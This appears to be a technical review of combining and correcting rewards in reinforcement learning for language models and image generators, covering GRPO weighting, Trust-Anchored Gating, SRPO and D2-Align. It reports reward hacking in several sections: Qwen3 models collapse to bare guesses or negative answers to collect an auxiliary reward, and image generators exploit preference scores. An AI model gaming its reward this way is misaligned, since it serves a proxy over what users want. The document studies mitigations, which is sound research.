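The theorem covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them symmetrically, never lowers the total when an output earns another reward, and gives a higher total for one reward than for none. If η and ρ are both below one, GRPO training under such a rule drives the probability of the easy behaviour to one, whatever the starting probabilities. In a simulation with the same values of η and ρ, the policy began with a 45% chance of the hard behaviour and a 5% chance of the easy one. The hard behaviour became more likely at first, but the easy one eventually replaced it. If the user's true goal weighted correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the final policy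 would score 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the hard behaviour.

The theorem describes average updates on a single prompt, and real training is noisier. It also assumes that the easy behaviour always earns its own reward. If it earned that reward less reliably than the hard behaviour earned the primary one, the equal-weight sum would favour the hard behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that symmetric rules favour the more reliable reward, and in practice this is often the less important one.

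### Lowering the weight on the easy reward

Unequal weights can help in this model. The hard behaviour has the higher average reward when ρ times the primary weight exceeds the auxiliary weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds if ρ is above 1/9, so the shortcut still has the higher average reward only on very hard prompts.

But GRPO's normalisation can undo the lower weight on those prompts. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and two are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A brevity weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages.

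Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with two sizes of the language model Qwen3. One auxiliary reward gave a point for answers under 200 tokens. The other was deliberately faulty and gave a point if the final answer was a negative number, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows pass@4, the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

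| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up giving bare guesses about nine tokens long. The 4B model scored 0.220, up from 0.076 before training but only about a third of what it achieved when trained on correctness alone.

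Lowering the auxiliary weight to 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases, the 4B model with the faulty reward. Li and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on the same reward with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run eventually gave negative answers almost 100% of the time. Tuning the weights on the 4B model would not have revealed this problem in the 1.7B model.

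### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the method in the table's last row, makes one reward a condition for the other:

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

Li and colleagues score correctness and brevity as 0 or 1 each, and set λ to 1. A wrong answer then earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short one earns 1. They prove that, in their mathematical model, this reward leads GRPO to the hard behaviour from any starting point, as long as ρ is above zero.

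With the brevity reward, the 4B model reached a pass@4 of 0.581 under the gate and 0.220 under equal weights. The gated model's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower. When correct long answers no longer earned a half-point and only correct, short answers got credit, the 4B model again collapsed to nine-token guesses and scored 0.219.

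The gate also worked for programming, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Equal weights lowered the 4B model's pass@4 to 0.350, mostly because they rewarded fast programs that gave wrong results. With the gate, the model scored 0.595, about the same as after training on correctness alone, and its programs ran about 11% faster.

TAG requires one reward to be chosen as trusted. To choose it, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward whose copy moved least from the original. They reason that the original model almost never takes the shortcuts, so a copy has to move a long way to learn one. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried, but they acknowledge that a reward can cause little movement and still not match what the user wants.

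The gate rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, which neither reweighting nor projection can do. With fixed weights, a short wrong answer scores zero only if brevity has zero weight, and then a short correct answer scores no higher than a long correct one. Projecting out brevity would remove it from the reward for every answer, including correct ones.

With λ = 1, the formula equals half of correctness plus half of (correctness × brevity). So the gate is a weighted sum of correctness and a new reward for being both correct and brief. The gate changes what the second reward measures, which reweighting the original two rewards cannot do.

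### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then normalises the total. A related method, MO-GRPO, leaves out the last step.

Suppose that one of eight answers is correct but long, four are short and wrong, and three are long and wrong. Ordinary GRPO with equal weights gives the correct answer and each short one the same advantage, 0.77. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer 1.65 and each short one 0.62, because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is smaller for correctness since only one answer is correct. But the total push towards a behaviour is the sum of the advantages of all the answers that show it. The four short answers together get 2.49, so training still pushes harder towards short answers than towards the correct one. If no answer in the group is correct, normalising the rewards separately gives correctness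 no influence.

This may explain why the results are mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, replacing GRPO with GDPO under equal weights raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%, and using AMRP's weights with GDPO raised it to 57.2%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed about as badly as the plain sum. With the brevity reward, MO-GRPO's pass@4 scores were 0.151 for the smaller model and 0.217 for the larger one.

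### Adding CLIP to HPS in image training

For image generators, the closest test of mixing comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 alone and on HPS v2.1 plus CLIP. They ran both versions for 300 steps with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generation. Because HPS and CLIP are both training rewards, the more informative scores are ImageReward and GenEval, which measures whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

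| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 | 1.670 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS only | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 | 1.664 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.581 | 1.520 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS only | 0.367 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 1.703 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.317 | 0.636 | 1.744 |

Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score but made both generators much worse at following prompts, as measured by GenEval. Adding CLIP as a second reward lowered the HPS score in both cases, which is no loss if part of the earlier gain came from exploiting HPS. For Flow-GRPO, adding CLIP also raised the CLIP and ImageReward scores and recovered about four fifths of the GenEval score that training on HPS alone had lost.

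For DanceGRPO, adding the second reward recovered about two fifths of the lost GenEval score, but ImageReward fell sharply. The CLIP score also fell, from 0.293 to 0.286, even though it was now one of the training rewards. A reward can fall if its covariance with the total is negative, but a drop this small could also be due to chance differences between training runs. With both methods, GenEval stayed below its level before training.

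Chen and colleagues describe DanceGRPO as sensitive to the weights in the mixture, so better weights might have produced a better result. They also ran these comparisons to support their own competing method. The table is good evidence that adding a reward can help, but weaker evidence of how well a carefully tuned mixture would do.

### What the second reward needs to measure

Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on two rewards, separately and together: HPS and Grounding DINO, an object detector used to reward pictures that contain the requested objects. On the WISE benchmark, Janus-Pro scored 0.355 for realism before training, 0.410 after training on the detector alone, 0.452 after training on HPS alone and 0.481 after training on both. Training on both also gave higher scores for consistency with the prompt than training on either reward alone.

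The pictures still had garish colours, duplicated limbs and warped objects. Neither reward discourages malformed objects. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 test pairs on which HPS had barely beaten chance.

Hong and colleagues then built a reward for this fault, called ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "no". They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS and the detector raised realism from 0.481 to 0.577, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.596 to 0.521. Adding it to HPS without the detector raised realism to 0.576, so the detector contributed almost nothing to realism when ArtifactReward was included. In the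 algebra of weights, ArtifactReward acts as an opposing reward that makes the target reachable again.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found a different fault when they used GenEval itself as the training reward. The pictures contained the right objects, but their backgrounds were simplified or missing. Adding HPS produced richer scenes and delayed the problem, but the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so they recommend stopping early. A KL penalty also slowed the decline, but runs with and without it looked much the same at similar rewards. The evidence for these effects is mainly example pictures. A gate that made the other reward conditional on GenEval would probably not have helped, because the pictures with missing backgrounds passed GenEval.

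Mixing rewards can also slow learning. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium either on GenEval alone or on GenEval, HPS and CLIP with equal weights. After 300 iterations with GRPO, the GenEval score was 0.962 for GenEval alone and 0.771 for the mix. With their own method, the scores were 0.976 and 0.924, but the HPS score was lower than with GRPO.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, saw a similar slowdown when they trained a generator to write legible text in its pictures. Their mixture weighted legibility at 0.8, and an aesthetic score and ImageReward at 0.1 each. The generator learned much more slowly with this mixture than with their own method, GARDO, which trains on legibility alone. This comparison measures learning speed and does not show whether the mixture reduced reward hacking.

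GARDO instead uses the same two extra rewards to detect suspiciously high legibility scores. It flags pictures that rank much higher for legibility than for the other two rewards, and applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious 10% or so. After 600 steps, GARDO reached a legibility score of 0.92, while plain GRPO without a KL penalty reached 0.93. On HPSv3, which neither method used in training, the generator scored 9.70 before training, 9.75 after GARDO and 8.11 after plain GRPO. An extra reward can thus help identify which high scores to distrust, even if it isn't added to the training total.

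### One good reward against four mixed ones

Ba and colleagues tested several weighted mixtures of four image rewards. In their tests, ICT and HP predicted human choices with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. They measured how often a trained generator's picture scored higher than the original generator's on both ICT and HP. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, this would happen 25% of the time.

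The best of the four mixtures reached 29.5%, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone. That mixture gave ICT and HP four times as much weight as HPS and CLIP. Even so, its pictures beat the original 80% of the time on HPS, 57% on HP and 52% on ICT. Here too, a reward with a small weight had a large effect on what the generator learned.

The proposed alternative, Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), replaces the weighted sum with targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and the method keeps the scores of those on the Pareto front as targets. Optimal transport matches one set of points to another so that the total distance between them, here the squared distance between scores, is as small as possible. Training reduces this distance, which moves the scores of new pictures towards the front. During training, GPT-4o inspects pictures for early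 signs of reward hacking and removes any reward that seems responsible. Training then continues on the remaining rewards, with the best new pictures as targets.

PG-OT beat the original on both ICT and HP 48.0% of the time. Two variants that kept the separate targets for each prompt but left out optimal transport did so 28% and 30% of the time. But PG-OT dropped the two weak rewards during training, while every weighted mixture kept all four. Ba and colleagues did not train a generator on a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from optimal transport and how much from removing the weak rewards. *Strong Reward Only*, which presents the same method and headline results, concludes that the success of multi-reward training "critically depends on the reliability of the underlying reward models".

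Human judges preferred PG-OT's pictures to those from a model trained on one of the four-reward mixtures in 79.6% of comparisons. They preferred PG-OT's pictures to those from a model trained on HP alone in only 61.3%, so this single reliable reward came closer to PG-OT than a mixture that included it.

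## How does scoring an image against two opposed prompts cancel a bias?

A weighted sum can cancel a bias only if another reward has the opposite bias, and reward models trained on similar data may not have opposite biases. In September 2025, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, proposed getting the opposing reward from the same model. Their method, SRPO, scores each image against two prompts, one with a word for what the developer wants and one with a word for what they don't want. Training then increases the first score minus the second.

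### From one prompt to two

Changing the text prompt changes what a CLIP-type reward model rewards, with no retraining. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", SRPO works as follows:

1. Put a control phrase in front of the prompt to make a wanted version, such as "Realistic photo. A dog on a beach", and an unwanted version, such as "CG render. A dog on a beach".
2. Use the reward model's text encoder to turn these into two embeddings, C1 (wanted) and C2 (unwanted).
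3. Use its image encoder to turn the generated picture into an embedding, f_img.
4. Subtract one score from the other:

reward = f_img · C1 − f_img · C2 = f_img · (C1 − C2)

Shen and colleagues also describe a simpler version that uses only the wanted prompt. It shifts the score towards the control word, but they note that it keeps the reward model's biases, which the subtraction is meant to remove.

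Scoring with opposed prompts is older than SRPO. In *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, Wang, Chan and Loy (2022) used CLIP to rate photographs without training it for the task. The similarity between a photograph and a single prompt such as "Good photo." tracked human ratings poorly, partly because words are ambiguous ("a rich image" might be full of content or show wealth). Adding the opposite prompt, "Bad photo.", made the intended meaning clearer and the ratings much more accurate. Their score is exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)), where s1 and s2 are the photograph's similarities to the good and bad prompts. This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(s1 − s2))), so it depends only on s1 − s2, the difference that SRPO uses as its reward.

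This score agreed with human raters about 80% of the time on five abstract qualities, including whether a picture looked natural or synthetic. That is encouraging for SRPO, but rating existing photographs is easier than guiding a generator's training, which will push the generator toward images that the score overrates.

### When the bias cancels and when it doesn't

Suppose for simplicity that the embeddings have just three axes: realism, saturation and how well the picture matches "a dog on a beach". The reward model's bias towards saturation is equally strong under both prompts.

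| | Realism | Saturation | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, wanted prompt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C2, unwanted prompt | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C1 − C2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a natural-looking photo might be at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and a garish render at (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). With the wanted prompt alone, the render scores 1.26 and the photo 0.93, even though the prompt asks for a realistic photo. Subtracting the opposed prompt's score cancels the saturation bias, so the photo scores 0.64 and the render 0.16.

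If the bias is 0.9 under the wanted prompt but only 0.6 under the unwanted one, the difference becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0), which leaves a third of the original bias. The photo still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.43, but training can now raise the score by making a picture more saturated without making it more realistic.

The bias cancels exactly only if C1 and C2 give it the same weight. The image encoder determines how saturation shows up in the image embedding, but the text embedding determines how much it counts towards the score. Shen and colleagues argue that reward bias comes mainly from the image encoder, because the training signal passes back to the generator through that encoder and not through the text encoder, but this explanation leaves out the text embedding's effect on the score.

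An example from Chen and colleagues suggests that the weights can differ. HPS v2.1 gave a high score to a glossy, over-rendered image, and adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered it. If gloss counts for 0.6 under "realistic photo" and 0.9 under "CG render", the difference is −0.3, and SRPO penalises gloss instead of ignoring it. This would suit a developer who wants realism. But the subtraction keeps every feature that the reward model weights differently under the two phrases, including any the developer didn't consider. If the reward model associates "photo" with dull colours, training will make the pictures duller.

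The table also shows that the subtraction cancels the reward for matching the prompt along with the bias, because both prompts mention the dog and the beach. By itself, the difference gives a realistic photo of a cat in a kitchen the same score as an equally realistic photo of a dog on a beach. In practice, the generator already follows prompts before SRPO begins, and the training is short, so it may have little time to drift.

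### How subtraction differs from projection

Orthogonal projection could remove the saturation bias from C1 directly. Projecting out the saturation axis leaves (0.5, 0, 0.7), which still rewards a match with the prompt but has no saturation bias, regardless of how the unwanted prompt would have scored. This requires first finding the direction for saturation in the embedding space. SRPO needs only two phrases, though it leaves any part of the bias that differs between them.

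Projecting the unwanted embedding out of the wanted one would give a different result from subtracting it. Suppose the wanted embedding is C1 = (0.8, 0.6) and the unwanted one is C2 = (0, 1), both of length one. Projection leaves (0.8, 0), so the unwanted feature has no effect on an image's score. Subtraction gives (0.8, −0.4), so the feature lowers the score.

When C1 and C2 have the same length, the subtraction does project out one direction, that of their average. C1 − C2 is at right angles to the average and is exactly twice what remains of C1 after projecting the average out. In the example just given, the average is (0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with C1 − C2, which is (0.8, −0.4), is zero. SRPO therefore removes what the two prompts have in common, on the assumption that the bias is part of it.

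In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot to hold poses. They used a goal prompt, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a neutral baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot". Their method explicitly projects each camera image's embedding onto the line through the two prompts' embeddings, then scores the image by how close the projected embedding is to the goal prompt's embedding. A parameter α sets the strength of the projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

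At full strength, the robot's reward depends on an image only through the image's dot product with the vector from the baseline embedding to the goal embedding. SRPO's reward is the same kind of quantity, but it keeps rising as long as the generator can push the image further in the wanted direction, whereas the robot's reward peaks at the goal.

Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the line between two prompts may not capture everything relevant to the task, and they found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1. For the kneeling task, some projection brought the reward closer to human labels of which images showed a kneeling robot. This suggests that removing everything the two prompts share can discard useful information, although a result about a robot's pose may not apply to the texture of a photograph.

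### A version with adjustable strength

Shen and colleagues offer an alternative formula, modelled on classifier-free guidance, a technique in which an image generator exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without a prompt:

reward = f_img · (k × C1 + (1 − k) × C2)

At k = 1 this is the ordinary score for the wanted prompt, and larger values of k push further away from the unwanted one. They present it as another way to design the same reward, but the equations imply that it treats a shared bias differently. The coefficients k and 1 − k add up to one, so anything C1 and C2 have in common remains in full, whatever the value of k.

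With the embeddings in the table, k = 2 gives (1.3, 0.9, 0.7) and k = 5 gives (3.7, 0.9, 0.7). The saturation bias stays at 0.9 while the realism term grows, so the bias per unit of realism falls from 1.8 at k = 1 to 0.69 at k = 2 and 0.24 at k = 5. The natural photo outscores the garish render when k is above about 1.7. But if two pictures are equally realistic, the more saturated one always scores higher.

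The formula changes only the relative size of the bias, as a change of weights does. Its advantage over plain subtraction is that it keeps the reward for matching the prompt, though it also keeps the bias. Increasing k enough brings the direction as close as one likes to C1 − C2, but it also makes matching the prompt count for almost nothing. Neither formula lets a developer keep the shared reward for following the prompt while dropping a shared bias, because the two phrases do not separate them.

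Shen and colleagues also allow the wanted and unwanted scores to be scaled separately. If the unwanted score is multiplied by 0.8, the saturation bias in the table becomes 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 and no longer cancels. In the instructions published with their code, they recommend adjusting such coefficients by hand, for example by setting one of the penalty's coefficients slightly above one of the reward's to correct over-saturated colours. So SRPO still involves choosing weights, but they apply to two scores from the same reward model.

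### Training on the early steps

Direct-Align, the second half of the method, deals with how the reward reaches the generator. As an image generator turns noise into a picture, the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in texture and colour. Earlier methods send the reward's gradient back through these steps, which takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable when many steps are included. Two of these methods, ReFL and DRaFT, therefore train only on late steps, where a generator can easily learn a colour cast or a smooth finish.

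Direct-Align starts from a finished image and adds noise that it has generated itself:

noisy image = α × clean image + σ × noise

Because the noise is known, simple algebra recovers the clean image exactly. That would leave the generator with nothing to learn, so Direct-Align lets it predict a small part of the noise, Δσ, and uses the known noise for the rest:

recovered image = (noisy image − Δσ × predicted noise − (σ − Δσ) × known noise) / α

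Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 1, with α = 0.1 and σ = 0.9, so its noisy value is 0.95. If the generator predicts noise of 0.9 instead of 1 and has to remove all of it, the recovered pixel is 1.4, far from 0.5. If it removes only the Δσ = 0.025 portion, the recovered pixel is 0.525. The reward model then receives a nearly clean image, and its gradient can pass back through the generator's one small contribution.

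In Shen and colleagues' example pictures, this recovers an image's rough structure at the noisiest 5% of the process, and at 25% the result looks almost identical to the original. They repeat the procedure at several noise levels for each image and give the late steps less weight.

They also tested whether late steps cause reward hacking. Using PickScore as the reward, they trained one model on the earliest, noisiest quarter of the process, one on the last, least noisy quarter and one on the whole process. Annotators compared the three models' pictures for 200 prompts and marked the worst one as hacked if it looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the model trained only on late steps much more often than the one trained only on early steps. Some protection against reward hacking therefore comes from the choice of steps rather than the reward's direction, which matters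 when judging SRPO.

Direct-Align can also invert a step, adding the predicted noise instead of removing it. Inversion flips the sign of the generator's contribution, so training towards the unwanted prompt during an inverted step pushes the generator away from it. SRPO can therefore apply the wanted prompt at one noise level and the unwanted prompt at another.

This departs slightly from the formula for the reward. If the two scores come from different noise levels, they no longer apply to the same recovered image, and a bias cancels only as far as it affects both images equally. In a comparison, subtracting the scores directly gave slightly less realistic pictures with slightly simpler textures than inversion did, but Shen and colleagues still call the results competitive. Inversion therefore refines the results, but most of the benefit seems to come from the subtraction. Methods that can't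 run a step in reverse could also use the same reward by subtracting the scores directly.

### The experiment

Shen and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. They compared SRPO with Direct-Align on the plain HPSv2.1 score, with their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT, and with DanceGRPO. Training took 5.3 GPU-hours with SRPO, or about ten minutes on 32 GPUs, and 480 GPU-hours with DanceGRPO.

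Ten trained annotators and three experts judged pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. They graded realism, detail, match with the prompt and aesthetic quality as Excellent, Good, Pass or Fail. A picture earned an overall grade of Excellent only if it was Excellent on all four criteria. The last three columns of the table give the share of Excellent grades.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
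|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.289 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

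All four methods that trained on the plain score raised HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, but none raised the overall human grade. People liked the SRPO model best, and its share of Excellent grades rose more than fivefold, but anyone choosing between these models by HPSv2.1 or ImageReward would have rejected it because SRPO barely changed either score.

The gain from 5.3% to 29.4% is too large to be chance. Even if all five annotators always agreed, leaving only 500 independent judgements per model, it would be about ten times its standard error. The fall from 5.3% to 3.9% for Direct-Align alone would be about one standard error, so it could be chance.

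The share of Excellent grades makes the improvement look larger than an average grade would. The guidelines required annotators to lower the realism grade by one level for each fault, such as an oily surface, over-saturated colours or unnatural highlights along edges. If most of FLUX.1-dev's pictures had only one such fault, removing it would move many of them from Good to Excellent.

The GenEval score fell from 0.678 to 0.665 with SRPO, so the generator did not get better at including the right objects. Direct-Align alone scored 0.668, so most of this small drop appears there too. Cancelling the reward for matching the prompt therefore seems to have done little harm in ten minutes of training, though a longer run might have gone differently.

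### Does the gain come from cancelling a bias?

The best evidence is the comparison between the last two rows. Both models started from FLUX.1-dev, used HPSv2.1 and trained with Direct-Align, so the difference between 3.9% and 29.4% must come from what SRPO does to the reward. But SRPO both adds a wanted phrase and subtracts the score for an unwanted one. The human study had no model trained on the wanted phrase alone, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction.

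The annotators' criteria were also close to what SRPO was trained for. Shen and colleagues give "realistic" as their example of a wanted attribute, and the annotators graded realism. The other methods were trained on a general score for human preference, and the annotators then marked their images down for looking artificial. Part of SRPO's advantage may come from being trained for the quality its developers planned to measure. That is useful to somebody who wants realism, but it is different from cancelling a bias.

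The aesthetics grades are some evidence against this objection. Annotators judged composition, lighting and colour without reference to the prompt, and the share of Excellent grades rose about as much as it did for realism. But the same annotators graded the same pictures on both, so they may have given some pictures a better aesthetics grade because they looked realistic.

SRPO training was much better at producing realistic pictures than asking for realism in the prompt. Shen and colleagues gave the SRPO model 200 photography prompts and gave the original FLUX.1-dev the same prompts with words related to realism added.

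The evidence for SRPO's advantage over mixed rewards is much thinner. Shen and colleagues support their claim that mixing only trades one fault against another with pictures for a single prompt, a girl riding a grey wolf through a dark forest. They did not include a mixed-reward model in the human study or report a search over weights. Their experiment shows that changing the direction of HPSv2.1 beats using it unchanged, but not that it beats a good mixture.

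### Tests by others and later use

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide such a test in *RealGen*, although their aim was to promote their own method. RealGen trains FLUX.1-dev with three rewards. Two come from detectors of AI-generated images and are higher for pictures that the detectors classify as real. The third measures how well the picture matches the prompt. RealGen normalises each reward separately and adds the results with equal weights, so it is a mixed-reward system aimed at the same target as SRPO.

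The comparison used captions of 1,000 real photographs. AI models chose the more realistic picture from each pair, and some pairs included a real photograph. GPT-5 also scored the pictures for realism. In the table, "Effort" is a detector not used in RealGen's training, and higher numbers mean that it rated the pictures as more realistic. FLUX-Krea is a version of FLUX that its developers tuned on pictures chosen by people.

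| Model | Wins against real photographs | GPT-5 realism | Effort | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 | 31.2 | 13.6 |
| FLUX-Krea | 37.6% | 79.4 | 18.4 | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| SRPO | 40.7% | 81.3 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 12.4 |
| RealGen | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 13.6 |

These results confirm that SRPO makes FLUX.1-dev's pictures look much more realistic, at least to AI judges, on prompts its developers did not choose. They also roughly match Shen and colleagues' finding that SRPO surpasses FLUX-Krea. SRPO did better than FLUX-Krea against real photographs but won slightly fewer comparisons with other generators, 64.3% against FLUX-Krea's 66.4%.

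RealGen, which weights its rewards equally, did better than SRPO on every measure in the table. A sum of rewards can therefore produce realistic pictures without an obvious compromise if some of the rewards really measure realism. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between mixing and correcting rewards, because Ye and colleagues first trained their generator on selected examples and designed the benchmark themselves. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that mixing rewards can only balance one fault against another.

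Ye and colleagues also write that SRPO "still lacks in aesthetic quality", and its HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 scores are lower than those of FLUX.1-dev. But they point out that such scores can be too low for a realistic snapshot because it looks less artistic. The human annotators' grades deserve more weight on looks, even though SRPO's developers collected them. Chen and colleagues separately compare SRPO with a competing method that learns its direction.

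Tencent has used SRPO in a much larger model, the 80-billion-parameter generator described in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). Its training ended with SRPO and another method, ReDA, to make pictures clearer and more realistic. Before that, the developers had trained the model on human-annotated examples and preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on several reward models for different aspects of quality. They therefore used multiple rewards and directional correction one after the other rather than as alternatives. The report gives no result without SRPO, and several of SRPO's inventors worked on the model, so this shows that the company found the method useful but does not replicate the experiment. In February 2026, Shen and colleagues released code for applying SRPO to another generator, Qwen-Image.

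### Rewards that take no text

Some reward models score an image without a prompt, so there is no text to change. Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, for instance, rates how attractive an image is. For these models, Shen and colleagues make the unwanted example by adding a little noise to the generated image. They then score both versions and train on the difference between the scores.

Suppose the clean picture scores 6.2 and the noisy one 5.8, and a golden tint would add 0.5 to both. The difference is 0.4 with or without the tint, so training on the difference doesn't encourage the tint. This works for any bias that the noise doesn't change. A bias towards smooth surfaces might not cancel, because noise makes surfaces rougher and could lower the noisy picture's score, in which case the difference would still reward smoothness.

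This version rewards whatever a little noise spoils, and a developer can't direct it towards realism or any particular style. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's scores for noisy pictures may be inaccurate. They report, based on example pictures, that the method still reduces reward hacking.

### What control words can express

In SRPO, "user intent" means the direction defined by a pair of phrases in the reward model's text encoder. A developer chooses the phrases before training, and that choice affects every image the finished generator makes. The person who later types a prompt can't change it. How well the direction matches what anyone wants depends on how fully the phrases describe that preference and how accurately the encoder represents them.

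Rocamonde and colleagues saw the same two weak points in their robot experiments. A reward made from text will be wrong if the text leaves out something the person intended or if the model misreads it, and they expect the risk to grow as tasks become more complex. The word "realistic", for example, doesn't specify whether the person means skin texture, believable anatomy or the look of an unposed snapshot, and a generator could improve on one while getting worse at another.

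Small changes of wording can also have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues rated photographs with plain CLIP, using the prompts "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", the correlation with human ratings on one large dataset was 0.695. Changing the form of the prompts from "[word] photo." to "A photo of [word]." reduced it to 0.116, and replacing "good" and "bad" with "high quality" and "low quality" gave 0.537. These drops would be hard to predict from the meaning of the words. A reward model trained further on human choices may be less sensitive to wording.

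Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with rare words. They trained versions of the generator towards particular styles and asked annotators whether a picture from before or after the training fitted the style better. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2.1's training data, gave the best results. Training on the rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts, and annotators mostly rated the results about the same as the original model's. The Renaissance style appeared properly only if the user also named it in the prompt.

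Combining a rare word with a common one helped, because it makes the direction easier for the encoder to recognise. The Renaissance prompt paired "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting", and the comics prompt combined "anime", "comic" and "digital painting". The added words also change the target, because not every comic looks like anime.

The instructions with the SRPO code warn that the control words were written for HPSv2.1 and may work less well with PickScore, although Shen and colleagues report that PickScore trained faster and more stably and produced images of similar quality. With plain CLIP, which has not been trained on human preferences, the improvement was limited. Shen and colleagues also say that SRPO does not support image editing or OCR, which involves the text inside images, and recommend using Direct-Align alone for these tasks. Both tasks depend on details that the wanted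 and unwanted prompts would share, so subtracting one score from the other would cancel much of the useful reward.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may map a control phrase to a direction other than the intended one. They suggest fine-tuning a reward model to respond to control words, or replacing the words with learnable tokens. Chen and colleagues criticize hand-picked words because a vocabulary offers only a limited set of directions and choosing among them in advance is inefficient.

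## Can the correcting direction be learned instead of written by hand?

A phrase such as "realistic photo" corresponds to one point in a reward model's text-embedding space, but most points in that space match no phrase. A training algorithm can still search those points, as in Directional Decoupling Alignment (D2-Align), a method Chen and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

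### The two stages

D2-Align needs a CLIP-type reward model, and the main experiments use HPS v2.1.

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues freeze the generator and the reward model and train only one vector, b, which has as many entries as a text embedding. The generator makes a picture from a prompt whose text embedding is e, and b shifts e in two opposite directions:

e+ = normalise(e + b)

e− = normalise(e − b)

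To normalise a vector is to rescale it to length one. The guided embedding starts at e−, passes through e+ and ends beyond it:

guided embedding = e− + 1.5 × (e+ − e−)

The guided reward is the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding and the guided embedding. The first stage adjusts b for 3,000 steps to maximize this reward.

In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains on the guided reward for 20 steps. Both stages recover a clean picture from known noise, much as SRPO does.

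### What the guided embedding adds

The guided embedding equals 1.5 × e+ − 0.5 × e−. This is SRPO's adjustable-strength formula with k = 1.5, except that a learned pair of embeddings replaces the two written prompts. Without the normalisation, it simplifies to:

1.5 × (e + b) − 0.5 × (e − b) = e + 2b

With a scale of ω instead of 1.5, the multiple of b would be 2ω − 1. For a picture with embedding f_img, the reward is then:

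f_img · (e + 2b) = f_img · e + 2 × (f_img · b)

D2-Align keeps the original reward in full, including its biases, and adds a second reward, f_img · b, which is the same for every prompt. The result is still a weighted sum, but the second reward is learned in training, so the total can point outside the cone of the developer's original rewards.

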